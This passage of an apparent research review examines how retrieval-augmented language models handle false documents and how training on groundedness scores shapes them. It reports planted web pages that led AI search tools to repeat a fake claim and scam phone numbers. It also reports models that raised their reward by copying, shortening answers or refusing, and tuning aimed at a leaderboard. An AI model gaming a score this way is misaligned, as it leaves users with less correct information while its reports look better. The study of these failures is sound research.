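The instruction had the largest effect on how often the models gave the false answer. In a test with 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 then gave the false answer 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%, while the open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 still did so 51% and 71% of the time. This instruction is not a fix for RAG systems, though. All the documents in the test were false,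 so it doesn't measure how often a model would replace a correct document's answer with a wrong one. A model that ignores every document is also only as accurate as it is without them, which is about 50% or 60%.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) used longer and more realistic documents. The researchers chose 86 university-level questions in psychology, economics and health that all five of their models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model turned a plausible wrong answer into a document, such as an encyclopedia article. When given the question and the encyclopedia-style document, the five models chose the false answer in most cases, and only about a third of the responses pointed out that the document conflicted with the model's own knowledge.

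Luo and colleagues also tested the models on FaithEval's false documents in the same way, and the models followed those least. Claims such as that wood is magnetic are apparently easy to reject. A low score on FaithEval's counterfactual test may therefore mean mostly that a model recognizes absurd claims, and it is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a believable error.

In a further experiment, the models had to use the documents in realistic tasks, from updating personal notes to drafting an official leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Luo and colleagues had the models themselves rate plausibility, so part of this result could be circular, since a model that misses an error will also rate the document as plausible. Still, the result matches the ClashEval pattern, and it limits what overriding can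 achieve, because the errors that models catch are mostly ones a careful reader would catch too.

### When the model has no answer of its own

A model's own knowledge can't help it with a subject it never learned about. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional worlds of websites, with 15,476 articles about invented organizations and events. They removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, which left 587. Models could search and read as many articles as they needed, and the truthful articles supported the right answer several times over. With normal search results, GPT-5 was right 65.1% of the time. When the researchers put one believable false article at the top of the first results page, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 18.2%.

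Across the 1,000 questions, this attack makes the documents the model relies on less accurate and leaves no cases where overriding them would help. The only defense is to compare sources, but the models rarely searched further when sources disagreed.

### False pages in public products

In 2024, Google's AI Overviews recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza, which Wu and colleagues attribute, "presumably", to erroneous or satirical web pages. If that is right, the answers were supported by their sources but false. They were also absurd, and ordinary general knowledge was good reason to reject them.

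The BBC journalist Thomas Germain later tested a claim that is harder for a model to reject. He published an article on a personal website claiming to be a "world-champion competitive hot-dog eater", and by the next day AI tools including ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating it, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also lists AI Overviews among the systems that presented the claim as true. The models had probably learned nothing about Germain's eating record, so they had little knowledge to override the page. Google has since updated its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, but it says this only clarifies rules it already enforced.

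Scammers also used false pages to get AI systems from Google and OpenAI to display fake customer service numbers, and users who trusted the numbers were defrauded, according to the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025). The entry's summary is machine-written and gives few details. Checking the numbers against the impersonated companies' websites would have exposed the fakes.

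### The case for following documents

The best argument for following documents is that the model often knows nothing about the subject. *OrbitAI* (Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite on 80 questions about a small fictional company workspace with documents, task records and chat messages. The model got 23% right with no access to the workspace, 60% with the documents and 86% with all three sources. Nearly all of the 23% came from 16 questions that the workspace couldn't answer, where the correct response was to decline. On the other 64, the model was right about 4% of the time without the workspace. At 4%, with documents that are 92% accurate, the useful override rate would have to be nearly 300 times the harmful one for overriding the documents to improve accuracy.

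In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 9% of questions about recent news correctly without the article and 97% with it. On drug doses, which the model already knew a good deal about, the reference page still raised its accuracy from 58% to 86%. These documents were correct, so the figures show how accurate answers can be when they follow good sources.

A document determines the right answer only when the question is about what the text says, as when a tenant asks how much notice a lease requires. The lease can't establish whether a court would enforce the notice clause, and an answer that faithfully quotes an expired version of the lease can still be wrong.

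The tests that developers of legal models choose partly fit this distinction. *Thomson* (2026) evaluates a model for legal work on FaithEval's questions with missing information, where the model should answer "unknown", and on those with contradictory documents, where it should report the conflict. It leaves out the counterfactual questions. Declining to guess and spotting contradictions are both useful to a lawyer, and neither requires the model to repeat a claim it has reason to think is false.

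An answer that follows its document is also easier to check than one from a model's own knowledge, because a reader can open the page, compare it with the answer and see who published it. If the page is wrong, its owner can correct it once, and every later answer that uses it improves. Few readers open the sources, and those who do will find the same false statement there if the page is wrong, but seeing where a claim comes from is still useful. Someone who learned that the only source for a hot-dog-eating title was the champion's own website would probably doubt the claim.

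### The case against, and what can be said in reply

The most direct objection to always following the documents is the 60% column of the table. Nobody knows how accurate the pages retrieved from the open web are for a given question, and for well-known facts the model may well be more reliable. Defenders of document-following can reply that the remedy is better documents. Raising document accuracy from 60% to 92% gives a system that always follows its documents 320 more right answers, while the selective overrides in the example add 136 when document accuracy is 60% and 22 when it is 92%. This reply is convincing for a company that maintains its own files. It is much weaker for a search engine, which doesn't control the pages it retrieves, because people profit from planting false ones.

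Accuracy also doesn't measure how bad the wrong answers are. In the olanzapine example, GPT-4o rejected a page that gave 300 mg and answered 20 mg, when the correct maximum was 30 mg. Both numbers are wrong, so overriding the page lowered groundedness without improving accuracy. But 20 mg would be much safer for a patient than 300 mg. Where some errors are dangerous, it can make sense to override documents more often than the break-even rule suggests, particularly when a document's claim is wildly implausible.

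A model can also report the document's claim and then correct it, as one of the Sydney Harbour Bridge answers does. If the model is right, the reader gets the correct answer, and if it is wrong, the reader still has the document's answer and can check it. For most purposes this is better than silently copying the document or silently overriding it, as long as the model doesn't flag too many correct claims as errors.

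Current models rarely use this option. In the study by Luo and colleagues, Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but not in the answer, which is all that many users see. GPT-5.4 tended to carry out the task and correct the claim. Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse high-stakes tasks and less likely to flag the problem when it did comply.

Asking models to look for conflicts can also make them less accurate when their documents are consistent. Ming and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to report conflicting information to questions with consistent documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's fell from 85% to 83%. Those are 2024 models, and newer ones may lose less. But if a system's documents are usually right, the instruction could cause more errors than it catches. Developers can try to improve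 this trade-off through training or with better methods for deciding when a model should override its documents.

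## What training on a groundedness score teaches a model

Developers can use a groundedness score to train a model as well as to evaluate it. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior the developer never wanted. In experiments so far, models trained this way usually follow their documents more closely, but many also copy more, write less, or abandon true answers when a document is false.

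### How a score becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and the training software makes high-reward answers more likely. Most recent experiments on groundedness use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, typically seven or eight, and the software computes an advantage for each:

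A = (R − m) / s

Here R is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The software then raises the probability of every word in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

Suppose a model writes all five Sydney Harbour Bridge answers in one group. The page wrongly gives the opening year as 1923 instead of 1932. The table shows the answers' advantages under two rewards, the faithfulness score and the share of claims that are true.

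| What the answer does about the year | Faithfulness | Advantage if faithfulness is the reward | Share of true claims | Advantage if truth is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies 1923 from the page | 1.00 | +1.16 | 0.75 | −2.00 |
| Leaves it out | 1.00 | +1.16 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Reports 1923, then corrects it to 1932 | 0.80 | −0.32 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Gives 1932 without comment | 0.75 | −0.69 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
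| Reports 1923, corrects it and explains the error | 0.67 | −1.31 | 1.00 | +0.50 |

Rewarding faithfulness makes both copying the error and leaving out the year more likely, and it most strongly discourages the answer that explains the error. Rewarding truth makes only the copied error less likely. But a developer can compute faithfulness scores from the page alone, which is a large part of their appeal as a training signal.

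Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a fixed set of pairs instead. Each pair has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. A developer can build the pairs by scoring two answers for groundedness and marking the higher one as preferred. Training then minimizes

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, β controls how far the model may move from the original, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Nothing in the formula depends on why the developer prefers an answer, so DPO can train a model to prefer "Berlin" to "Paris" as readily as the reverse.

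### Where the two rewards disagree

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the documents are right 92% of the time and the model's own knowledge 70% of the time. Suppose the truth reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Who has the right answer | Questions | Groundedness reward favors | Truth reward favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document and model | 644 | The shared answer | The shared answer |
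| Only the document | 276 | The document's answer | The document's answer |
| Only the model | 56 | The document's answer, which is false | The model's answer |
| Neither | 24 | The document's answer, which is false | Neither answer |

The two rewards push the model in opposite directions on only 56 questions. On another 24, groundedness still rewards a false answer, while the truth reward gives both wrong answers a 0 and so has no effect unless the developer also gives some credit for declining to answer.

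A truth reward would also teach this model to follow its documents. When only one of them is right, the document is right 276 times and the model 56 times. If the documents were right only 60% of the time, those counts would be 180 and 280, and the truth reward would favor the model's own knowledge. The effect of a truth reward therefore depends on how accurate the training documents are, while a groundedness reward teaches the model to follow them in both cases.

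On the 644 questions where the document and the model agree, both rewards give the same score to a model that reads the document and one that answers from memory. Researchers who want to train a model to read therefore write counterfactual documents about facts it already knows. Questions about these documents all belong in the "only the model" row, which holds 5.6% of the questions in our example but can make up half or all of a training set.

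Developers can defend training a model to follow counterfactual documents by saying that these documents stand in for new information, such as this week's price list. This defense is much weaker for stable facts, such as whether wood is magnetic, because a document that contradicts the model about them is probably wrong.

### Rewarding summaries for entailment

Researchers tried groundedness as a reward before GRPO existed. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) started with models that could already summarize a BBC article in one sentence. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the article supports the summary, as estimated by an entailment classifier. They added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the model's word probabilities drift from those of the original model. Developers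 use such penalties to keep a model from losing its other abilities.

When the largest model (11 billion parameters) was trained with a weak penalty, the classifier accepted 94.7% of its summaries, up from 63.9%. Human raters, who checked 100 summaries per system, accepted far fewer, but their figure rose by about as much, from 27.3% to 56.6%. They accepted 23.6% of the journalists' own summaries. The training therefore improved support as people judge it, and did not just exploit the classifier's mistakes.

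Part of the improvement came from dropping details or making them less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict had changed during training, in most cases to "supported". In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, as when two people arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" became two people arrested. In 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" had "returned to Earth". Summaries by the weakly penalized model shrank from 21.7 words to 17.7 on average. Raters found that these shorter summaries captured the important points more often than before (78.0% vs. 61.6%), so the brevity did no harm in these one-sentence news summaries. The smallest model (220 million parameters) cut its summaries to about half the length of the journalists'.

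Through training, the model also picked up the classifier's tolerance for true details missing from the source. Of the 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 had a small addition such as a name, number or job title. The classifier accepted most of these additions, so the reward did not discourage them. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish Ambassador, though the article never mentioned his job. Roit and colleagues treat the title as true, but O'Malley was actually the United States ambassador to Ireland. They suspect that the classifier accepted such details because of its own knowledge.

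The main results don't include a test of the models' knowledge without documents or a test with false articles. Roit and colleagues do warn that automatic summaries can amplify misinformation when the input text is untrustworthy.

### Training on documents that are wrong on purpose

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models to prefer false answers that their documents support. They took facts about popular subjects from the database Wikidata, had GPT-4 write a passage around each fact, and then replaced the key name. In one example, the altered passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as an American and Željko Komšić as the president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country of citizenship. The preferred answer ends with Komšić, and the rejected one, which follows the real facts, ends with Charles III.

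The table gives results for four small models on questions that depend on a single changed fact. The last column is accuracy without a document on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common falsehoods. All numbers are percentages, before and after training.

| Model | Gave the document's false answer | Gave the true answer | TruthfulQA, no document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 → 92.3 | 25.6 → 3.3 | 32.9 → 31.7 |
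| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 → 69.7 | 44.3 → 12.7 | 40.8 → 41.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 → 78.6 | 40.5 → 11.0 | 54.7 → 52.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 → 74.3 | 43.3 → 11.6 | 42.8 → 43.0 |

The last column barely changes, so the models apparently kept what they knew. But the middle column fell by 71% to 87%, which means they used that knowledge much less often against a false document. Under ClashEval's scoring, that would be a loss of useful overrides. TruthfulQA can't detect it because it includes no documents. Bi and colleagues conclude that the alignment does not harm the models' factual abilities and recommend it as standard practice. That recommendation is too strong, especially since they also say that they have not tested the method extensively in typical RAG systems.

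*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes CANOE, a method that trains models on 10,000 short questions with passages that GPT-4o wrote from Wikidata facts. For half of the questions, the passages contain facts that were changed to be false. Of the questions with accurate passages, 2,000 have passages that state the answer plainly, 2,000 require several steps of reasoning, and 1,000 come with a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages.

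CANOE uses GRPO with the sum of three rewards. A short answer earns a point if it matches the expected answer exactly. A long answer earns one if the model can recover the expected answer from it without seeing the passage. The third point is for the correct format. The first reward, which Si and colleagues call an accuracy reward, measures groundedness, because the expected answer is false for half of the data.

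After this training, Llama 3 8B gave the document's answer on 74.6% of FaithEval's counterfactual questions, up from 52.0%. Its accuracy also improved when the documents were correct, rising from 59.3% to 84.9% on a version of the Bi benchmark with the true facts restored. On four ordinary question sets with retrieved passages, which are often noisy and may lack the answer, its accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%.

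When Si and colleagues replaced the false documents with accurate ones and trained again, the Llama model's average accuracy on the short-answer tests was 67.8%, compared with 73.1% for the full method and 51.9% before training. About three quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend on false documents, even though several of these tests consist of them. A developer who wants a model to read more carefully could probably get most of the benefit without teaching it to repeat falsehoods.

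When given no documents, the CANOE models answered FaithEval's questions about as accurately as the original models. Si and colleagues did not test whether the models could still reject a false document. Their counterfactual tests count the document's answer as correct, so losing that ability would raise a model's score.

They also ran Context-DPO themselves, with mixed results. Llama 3 8B gave the false answer more often on ConFiQA, Bi and colleagues' own benchmark (72.9% against 58.2%), but less often on FaithEval (37.5% against 52.0%). The training seems to have taught the model to follow one style of false document rather than documents in general. Researchers continue to build such training data. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), for example, swaps names in documents so that they conflict with a model's existing knowledge.

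### Rewarding reliance on a document

A developer can also reward a model for depending on its documents without asking a judge whether they support the answer. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, compare the probability of an answer when the model has all the documents with its probability when the most important supporting document is missing:

E(y) = log P(y | all documents) − log P(y | documents without the key one)

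If the answer depends on the key document, removing that document makes the answer much less likely, so E is large. The reward is E divided by the square root of the answer's length, or 0 if E is below a threshold. Without this division, the model learned to write repetitive answers that ran to the maximum length, because every extra word that drew on the document added to E.

Tan and colleagues trained on questions that require combining several documents, and tested on seven benchmarks. With its reasoning mode on, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 80.3% for correctness before this stage of training, 83.1% after training with a reward for correct answers and 85.0% with the reliance reward. Rewarding reliance can improve correctness more than rewarding correct answers does when the documents contain the right answers. In a separate check, the trained model answered 83.8% of questions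 correctly with documents and 27.9% without them. Its accuracy without documents stayed about the same throughout training, so the model learned to use documents better and gained no knowledge of its own.

The paper also describes "faithfully wrong" answers, in which a model accurately extracts information from a wrong document. To avoid rewarding them, Tan and colleagues tried multiplying the reliance reward by a correctness reward of 1 or 0. A copied falsehood then earns nothing, but a right answer that contradicts the document should also earn nothing, because the document makes that answer less likely and so its reliance reward is 0. On the 56 questions where only the model is right, the product would therefore be 0 for both the model's answer and the document's. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize a correct answer that contradicts a wrong document, and leave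 a solution to future work. They did not measure how often their models reject false documents.

### When training for right answers weakens groundedness

Training for accuracy can have the opposite side effect. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, studied on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and learns to match a larger "teacher" model's word probabilities at each step. The small model answered questions about scientific papers. To test whether it was using the paper it was asked about, they edited the passage that determined the answer, for example by changing a value, and asked again.

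After training, the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rose from 49.0% to 52.4% on the original papers but fell from 44.5% to 39.2% on the edited ones. Of the questions it answered correctly from the original paper, it kept the old answer after the edit on 35.8%, up from 20.1%. That increase was about 5 percentage points on questions where the untrained model, given no paper, only weakly preferred the original answer, and about 20 points where that preference was strongest. The paper supported 57.0% of the claims in the trained model's answers, down from 69.8%.

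As with the 644 questions, accuracy on ordinary documents rises whether a model gets better at reading or at recall, and here training apparently strengthened recall. That is a fault for these questions because they ask what a paper reports, so the correct answer is whatever the paper says.

The two goals did not have to conflict. When Xu and colleagues marked the decisive passage for the teacher but not for the small model, the small model's accuracy rose to 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the edited ones, both higher than before any distillation. They also trained on pairs of documents that support different answers to the same question, which undid 54% to 66% of the loss on edited papers and kept at least 80% of the gain on the originals.

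*Beyond Correctness* (2025) offers milder evidence for the same point. It reports that models rewarded only for their final answers do well on question answering, but their reasoning does not always follow the text they retrieved. Adding a faithfulness reward made the reasoning more faithful and left accuracy about the same on seven benchmarks.

Some researchers train models directly to recall facts without a document. Tian and colleagues used preference pairs for this in 2023, the year before Context-DPO applied DPO to document-following. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can bring out facts that a model almost never produces. On questions that OLMo, Llama and Qwen models had failed in all 128 attempts before training, the average reward began near zero and rose steadily, because the models occasionally answered correctly and training reinforced those answers.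 Groundedness rewards have no such effect, as the unchanged 27.9% in CTRL-RAG shows. But if the pattern that Xu and colleagues found is general, a model with stronger recall may also keep its own answers more often when a document contradicts them.

Bi and colleagues suspected such a trade-off in 2024, citing an earlier paper of theirs whose title includes "better factuality can lead to worse context-faithfulness". In their tests, larger and newer models followed false documents less often. GPT-4o followed them on 12.1% of the single-fact questions, compared with 61.5% for the older and much smaller Llama 2 7B. That trend doesn't seem to have lasted, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopt almost every false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's tests. The two sets of tests differ, but they suggest that developers can increase a model's knowledge and its deference to documents at the same time.

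Alignment training, which gives a model its values and safety habits, can weaken groundedness, as training for accuracy can. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) finds that alignment training makes a model less faithful to sources that oppose the views it learned. Removing the safety data from training improved faithfulness overall, mainly on safety topics, but slightly reduced it on the part of the test labeled "capability". In another experiment, the researchers trained a model with DPO on 1,119 pairs that favored faithful summaries of opposing sources. The resulting model was still faithful to fewer of the opposing sources (86.7%) than of the sources that agreed with its trained views (97.4%).

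### Copying

If a reward counts only supported sentences, the cheapest way to raise it is to copy. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, describe the incentive with a short formula. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the passages support, s_a the share of the model's own sentences that they support, and ρ the fraction of an answer's sentences that are copies. The share of supported sentences is then

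R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

In one set of model answers, human labelers found that 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves. At those rates, a model that raises its share of copied sentences from 20% to 80% raises its score from about 90% to 96%, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable than before.

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this score in several ways. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of questions that need answers several sentences long. "Empty" sentences need no evidence beyond the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how many of the expected short answers the response contains.

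| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Average words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

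Plain GRPO made the groundedness score nearly perfect but the answers much worse. Adding a KL penalty stopped the extra copying but more than doubled the refusals, and the model trained with a copying penalty declined most questions. In every case the score rose while the number of correct short answers fell. DPO did less damage than plain GRPO, but its answers were also shorter and contained more copied text.

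GRPO makes the problem worse because it gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the rest of the answer. Among the sentences in the original model's answers whose probability GRPO would change, it would make 75.5% of the supported sentences that the model wrote itself more likely, but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones.

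Pham and colleagues propose giving each sentence its own advantage. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. Across 20 combinations of models and test sets, the median effect was a 38% lower error rate in the models' own sentences and 46% more sentences of their own that the passages supported. Two language models compared whole answers and rated those from models trained this way on par with the untrained models' answers. They did not prefer any of the other trained models to the untrained ones. The new credit still depends on the passages being right, so a model that restates a false passage in its own words earns full credit.

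CANOE also reports copying. After Llama 3 8B was trained with ordinary GRPO on short answers alone, it began to answer everything with a fragment of the source. Asked to summarize an article about a struggling comedy club, it wrote only "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o's rating of the quality of its long answers fell from 64.3% before training to 23.5% after. Asking for both a long and a short answer, and rewarding both, solved the problem.

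### Brevity and silence

A model can also raise its groundedness score by making fewer claims. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 to answers with no unsupported sentences and 0 to all others. This rule is close to the one in FACTS Grounding but lacks its check for evasive answers. Half of their 4,000 training prompts came with documents. For the rest, a sentence counted as supported if reliable world knowledge backed it. To measure what the answers left out, they had language models write a checklist of key points for each question.

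| Model | Fully supported answers | Coverage of key points | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.4% → 41.2% | 45.9% → 33.4% | 16.0 → 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 20.6% → 51.2% | 36.4% → 16.3% | 19.4 → 8.6 |

A rough calculation suggests how much of the improvement came from shorter answers. If 21.4% of 16-sentence answers are fully supported, and sentences fail independently, each sentence is supported about 91% of the time. Answers of 11.7 sentences would then be fully supported about 32% of the time, which accounts for a bit more than half of the Qwen model's gain. For the DeepSeek model, the same calculation gives 50%, which accounts for almost the whole gain. This is only an estimate, because the figures are averages over four different benchmarks and errors tend to cluster, but the DeepSeek model may have become hardly any more reliable per sentence.

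The damage extended to creative writing, where the Qwen model's win rate against a fixed rival model fell from 20.8% to 10.8%. Rewarding coverage of the checklist instead raised coverage to 54.6% and the number of factual sentences to 36, but only 9.7% of answers were fully supported. Combining support, coverage and a small bonus for relevance gave the Qwen model 27.3% fully supported answers, 49.9% coverage and a creative-writing win rate of 29.2%, all better than before training. None of the rewards helped much when a model had to write about people and things from its own knowledge, and the share of fully supported answers in that test stayed near zero.

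Groundedness scores reward caution even when nobody has trained on them. In the Formula 1 benchmark of *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, the most precise model in Portuguese was grok-4.3. The race data supported 89% of its claims, but it covered only 46% of the facts that mattered and ranked last when the two measures were combined. GPT-5.5 was almost exactly as precise in Portuguese, however, and in English grok-4.3 had the best combined score of the six large models. Still, the precision ranking and the combined ranking differed in all three languages tested. When the models were asked to state every fact they could support, their average coverage in English fell from 60% to 47%.

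If a reward penalizes unsupported claims but not refusals, a model that is unsure will learn to refuse. *GRACE* (2026) makes the choice between answering and declining a separate stage of the reward. A response in the required format earns 0.5, and it can earn more only if the model also chooses correctly whether to answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* bases a reward on its paired documents, one with the answer and one without. If the document has the answer, a correct reply earns the most, and even a wrong reply earns more than declining. If it doesn't, only declining earns a reward. A model that always answers or always declines will therefore do badly on half of the data, but the reward encourages guessing when the document contains the answer.

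### Models tuned for a leaderboard

A developer could use the same methods to climb a public ranking. Vectara keeps its test articles private, so outsiders can't train on them directly. But HHEM-2.1-Open is public, and a developer could use it as a reward in the hope that the commercial version behind the leaderboard scores answers similarly. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, plain GRPO cut the share of unsupported sentences from 12.9% to 1.1%. A ranking based on that number would make the model look almost 12 times better, even though its answers had shrunk to 14 words and contained fewer correct facts.

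Finix-S1-32B, a model from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, has ranked near the top of Vectara's table. Tan and colleagues, who developed CTRL-RAG, also work at Ant Group, so the company does train models for faithfulness. But they trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, and their paper is not evidence that Ant Group tuned Finix for Vectara's test. The rank can't show whether it did, because a model that summarizes carefully can get the same score as one that has learned what HHEM accepts. Vectara also publishes answer rates and summary lengths, which would show if a model often refused or wrote very little, but not if it copied from the source.

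Tuning can raise scores a lot even on a metric that counts omissions, as the Formula 1 benchmark shows. Santillana, its developer, fine-tuned small models on explanations that a program generated from templates, using the same kinds of facts that the metric checks. A model with 1 billion parameters then got a combined score of 0.98 on races from a season it had not trained on, while the best large model in English got 0.86. Santillana warns that the small models may largely be imitating the templates, and that the real test is how they do on questions in another form.

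## Training and testing for both groundedness and truth

A developer who wants answers that are true as well as grounded needs a way to measure truth. Reference answers work when the answer is short, but a long answer can contain dozens of claims, too many to write a reference for each. Researchers therefore check the claims against a much larger body of text than the documents the model received, usually Wikipedia or web search results.

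### Checking claims against Wikipedia or the web

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had language models write short biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts (short statements with one piece of information each) and checked each against English Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the prompts it answers. The formula is the same as for Ragas faithfulness, but the evaluator picks the source, and the model under test need not have seen it. If Wikipedia supports all the true claims about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the answer that copies 1923 scores 0.75 and the answer that gives 1932 without comment scores 1.00, the reverse of their faithfulness scores.

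FActScore still measures support, though, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. They think a statement's truthfulness should depend on a source that users consider reliable, so they check whether Wikipedia supports a fact rather than whether it is "globally true". They assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, keeps all three assumptions.

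Wikipedia mostly meets these conditions for biographies, but not always. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity, an AI search product. One came from a contradiction within Wikipedia, where a table showed that the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala had won one award for best debut director but another passage wrongly claimed several. Another seven, such as a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan gave money to charity, were mostly claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention but probably would if they were true. FActScore counts unmentioned claims like these as errors.

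When an evaluator looks at only one page, a claim's absence from that page is weak evidence that the claim is false. For *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three annotators with full internet access checked 786 facts from biographies. FActScore's verdicts matched theirs only 70.0% of the time. In one case, it rejected the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page for one of the actors didn't mention the director, although the film's own page did.

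SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead. A language model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, drops irrelevant facts, writes search queries (five per fact by default) and decides whether the results support the fact. In the same test, SAFE matched the annotators 84.5% of the time, but checking one answer took about 28 minutes and cost $0.49. Zhao and colleagues' method checks Wikipedia first and runs a single web search only for facts that fail. It matched the annotators 89.3% of the time and cost about $0.07 an answer. They think it beat SAFE partly because search results show short snippets, which can mislead a judge.

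The choice between Wikipedia and Google may matter less than how much text the judge can search. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google Search with Wikipedia passage retrieval. Its counts per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported facts.

However, searching the web reintroduces the problem of false pages. A judge that searched for the BBC journalist's hot-dog-eating title while his fake article was online would probably have found the article and marked the claim as supported. Accepting support from either Wikipedia or the web makes this more likely, because one page is then enough to support a false claim.

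Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, take the opposite approach. Their judge reads up to ten search results and passes a claim only if the results support every part of it and none contradicts it, so one wrong page can cause a true claim to fail. That was rare in their human study of 320 claims. Annotators found conflicting results for seven and a plain contradiction for nine, but for 128 the results left some part of the claim unsettled.

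Song and colleagues' score also penalizes answers that make very few claims. Let S be the number of supported claims, n the total number of claims, and K the median number of claims that models make on that kind of task. Precision is P = S/n, recall is R = min(S/K, 1), and the score is 2PR/(P + R). Suppose K is 4 and the search results support every true claim about the bridge. The answer that omits the opening year has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.75, so it scores 0.86. The answer that gives 1932 scores 1, and the one that copies 1923 scores 0.75. This ranking is much closer to what a reader would want than the ranking under faithfulness, where the copied error and the omission tied for first.

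### Labelling both the source and the correctness of a claim

A team that checks every claim against both the document and the outside world can see why an answer failed. Perez (2026) comes close to this in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*. Perez's software uses open map and population data to compute a short brief about a place, including the number of residents and restaurants within walking distance. Sixteen configurations of open-weight models answered questions about places in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi. A judge labelled each claim by its source (the brief or outside knowledge) and by whether it was correct, giving four possible labels, which Perez illustrates with an invented answer about Paris.

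| Claim | Source | Correct? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The area has 8,440 residents | Brief | Yes | Brief-true |
| It has over 90 restaurants (the brief lists 79) | Brief | No | Brief-false |
| It is in the Marais district | Outside knowledge | Yes | Recall |
| It has three metro stations (the brief doesn't cover transport) | Outside knowledge | No support | Hallucination |

A plain groundedness score would mark both the Marais claim and the metro claim as unsupported. Perez's labels distinguish a model that adds accurate background from one that invents details.

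The labels can't show that a document is wrong, because Perez checks claims from the brief only against the brief. An outside claim that contradicts the brief counts as a hallucination even if it is true, so "The capital of France is Paris" would still fail against the Berlin sentence. This is reasonable when code computes the brief from known data, although OpenStreetMap can miss a restaurant and the population figure is an estimate. For pages from the open web, evaluators would also have to check whether the claims from the document are true.

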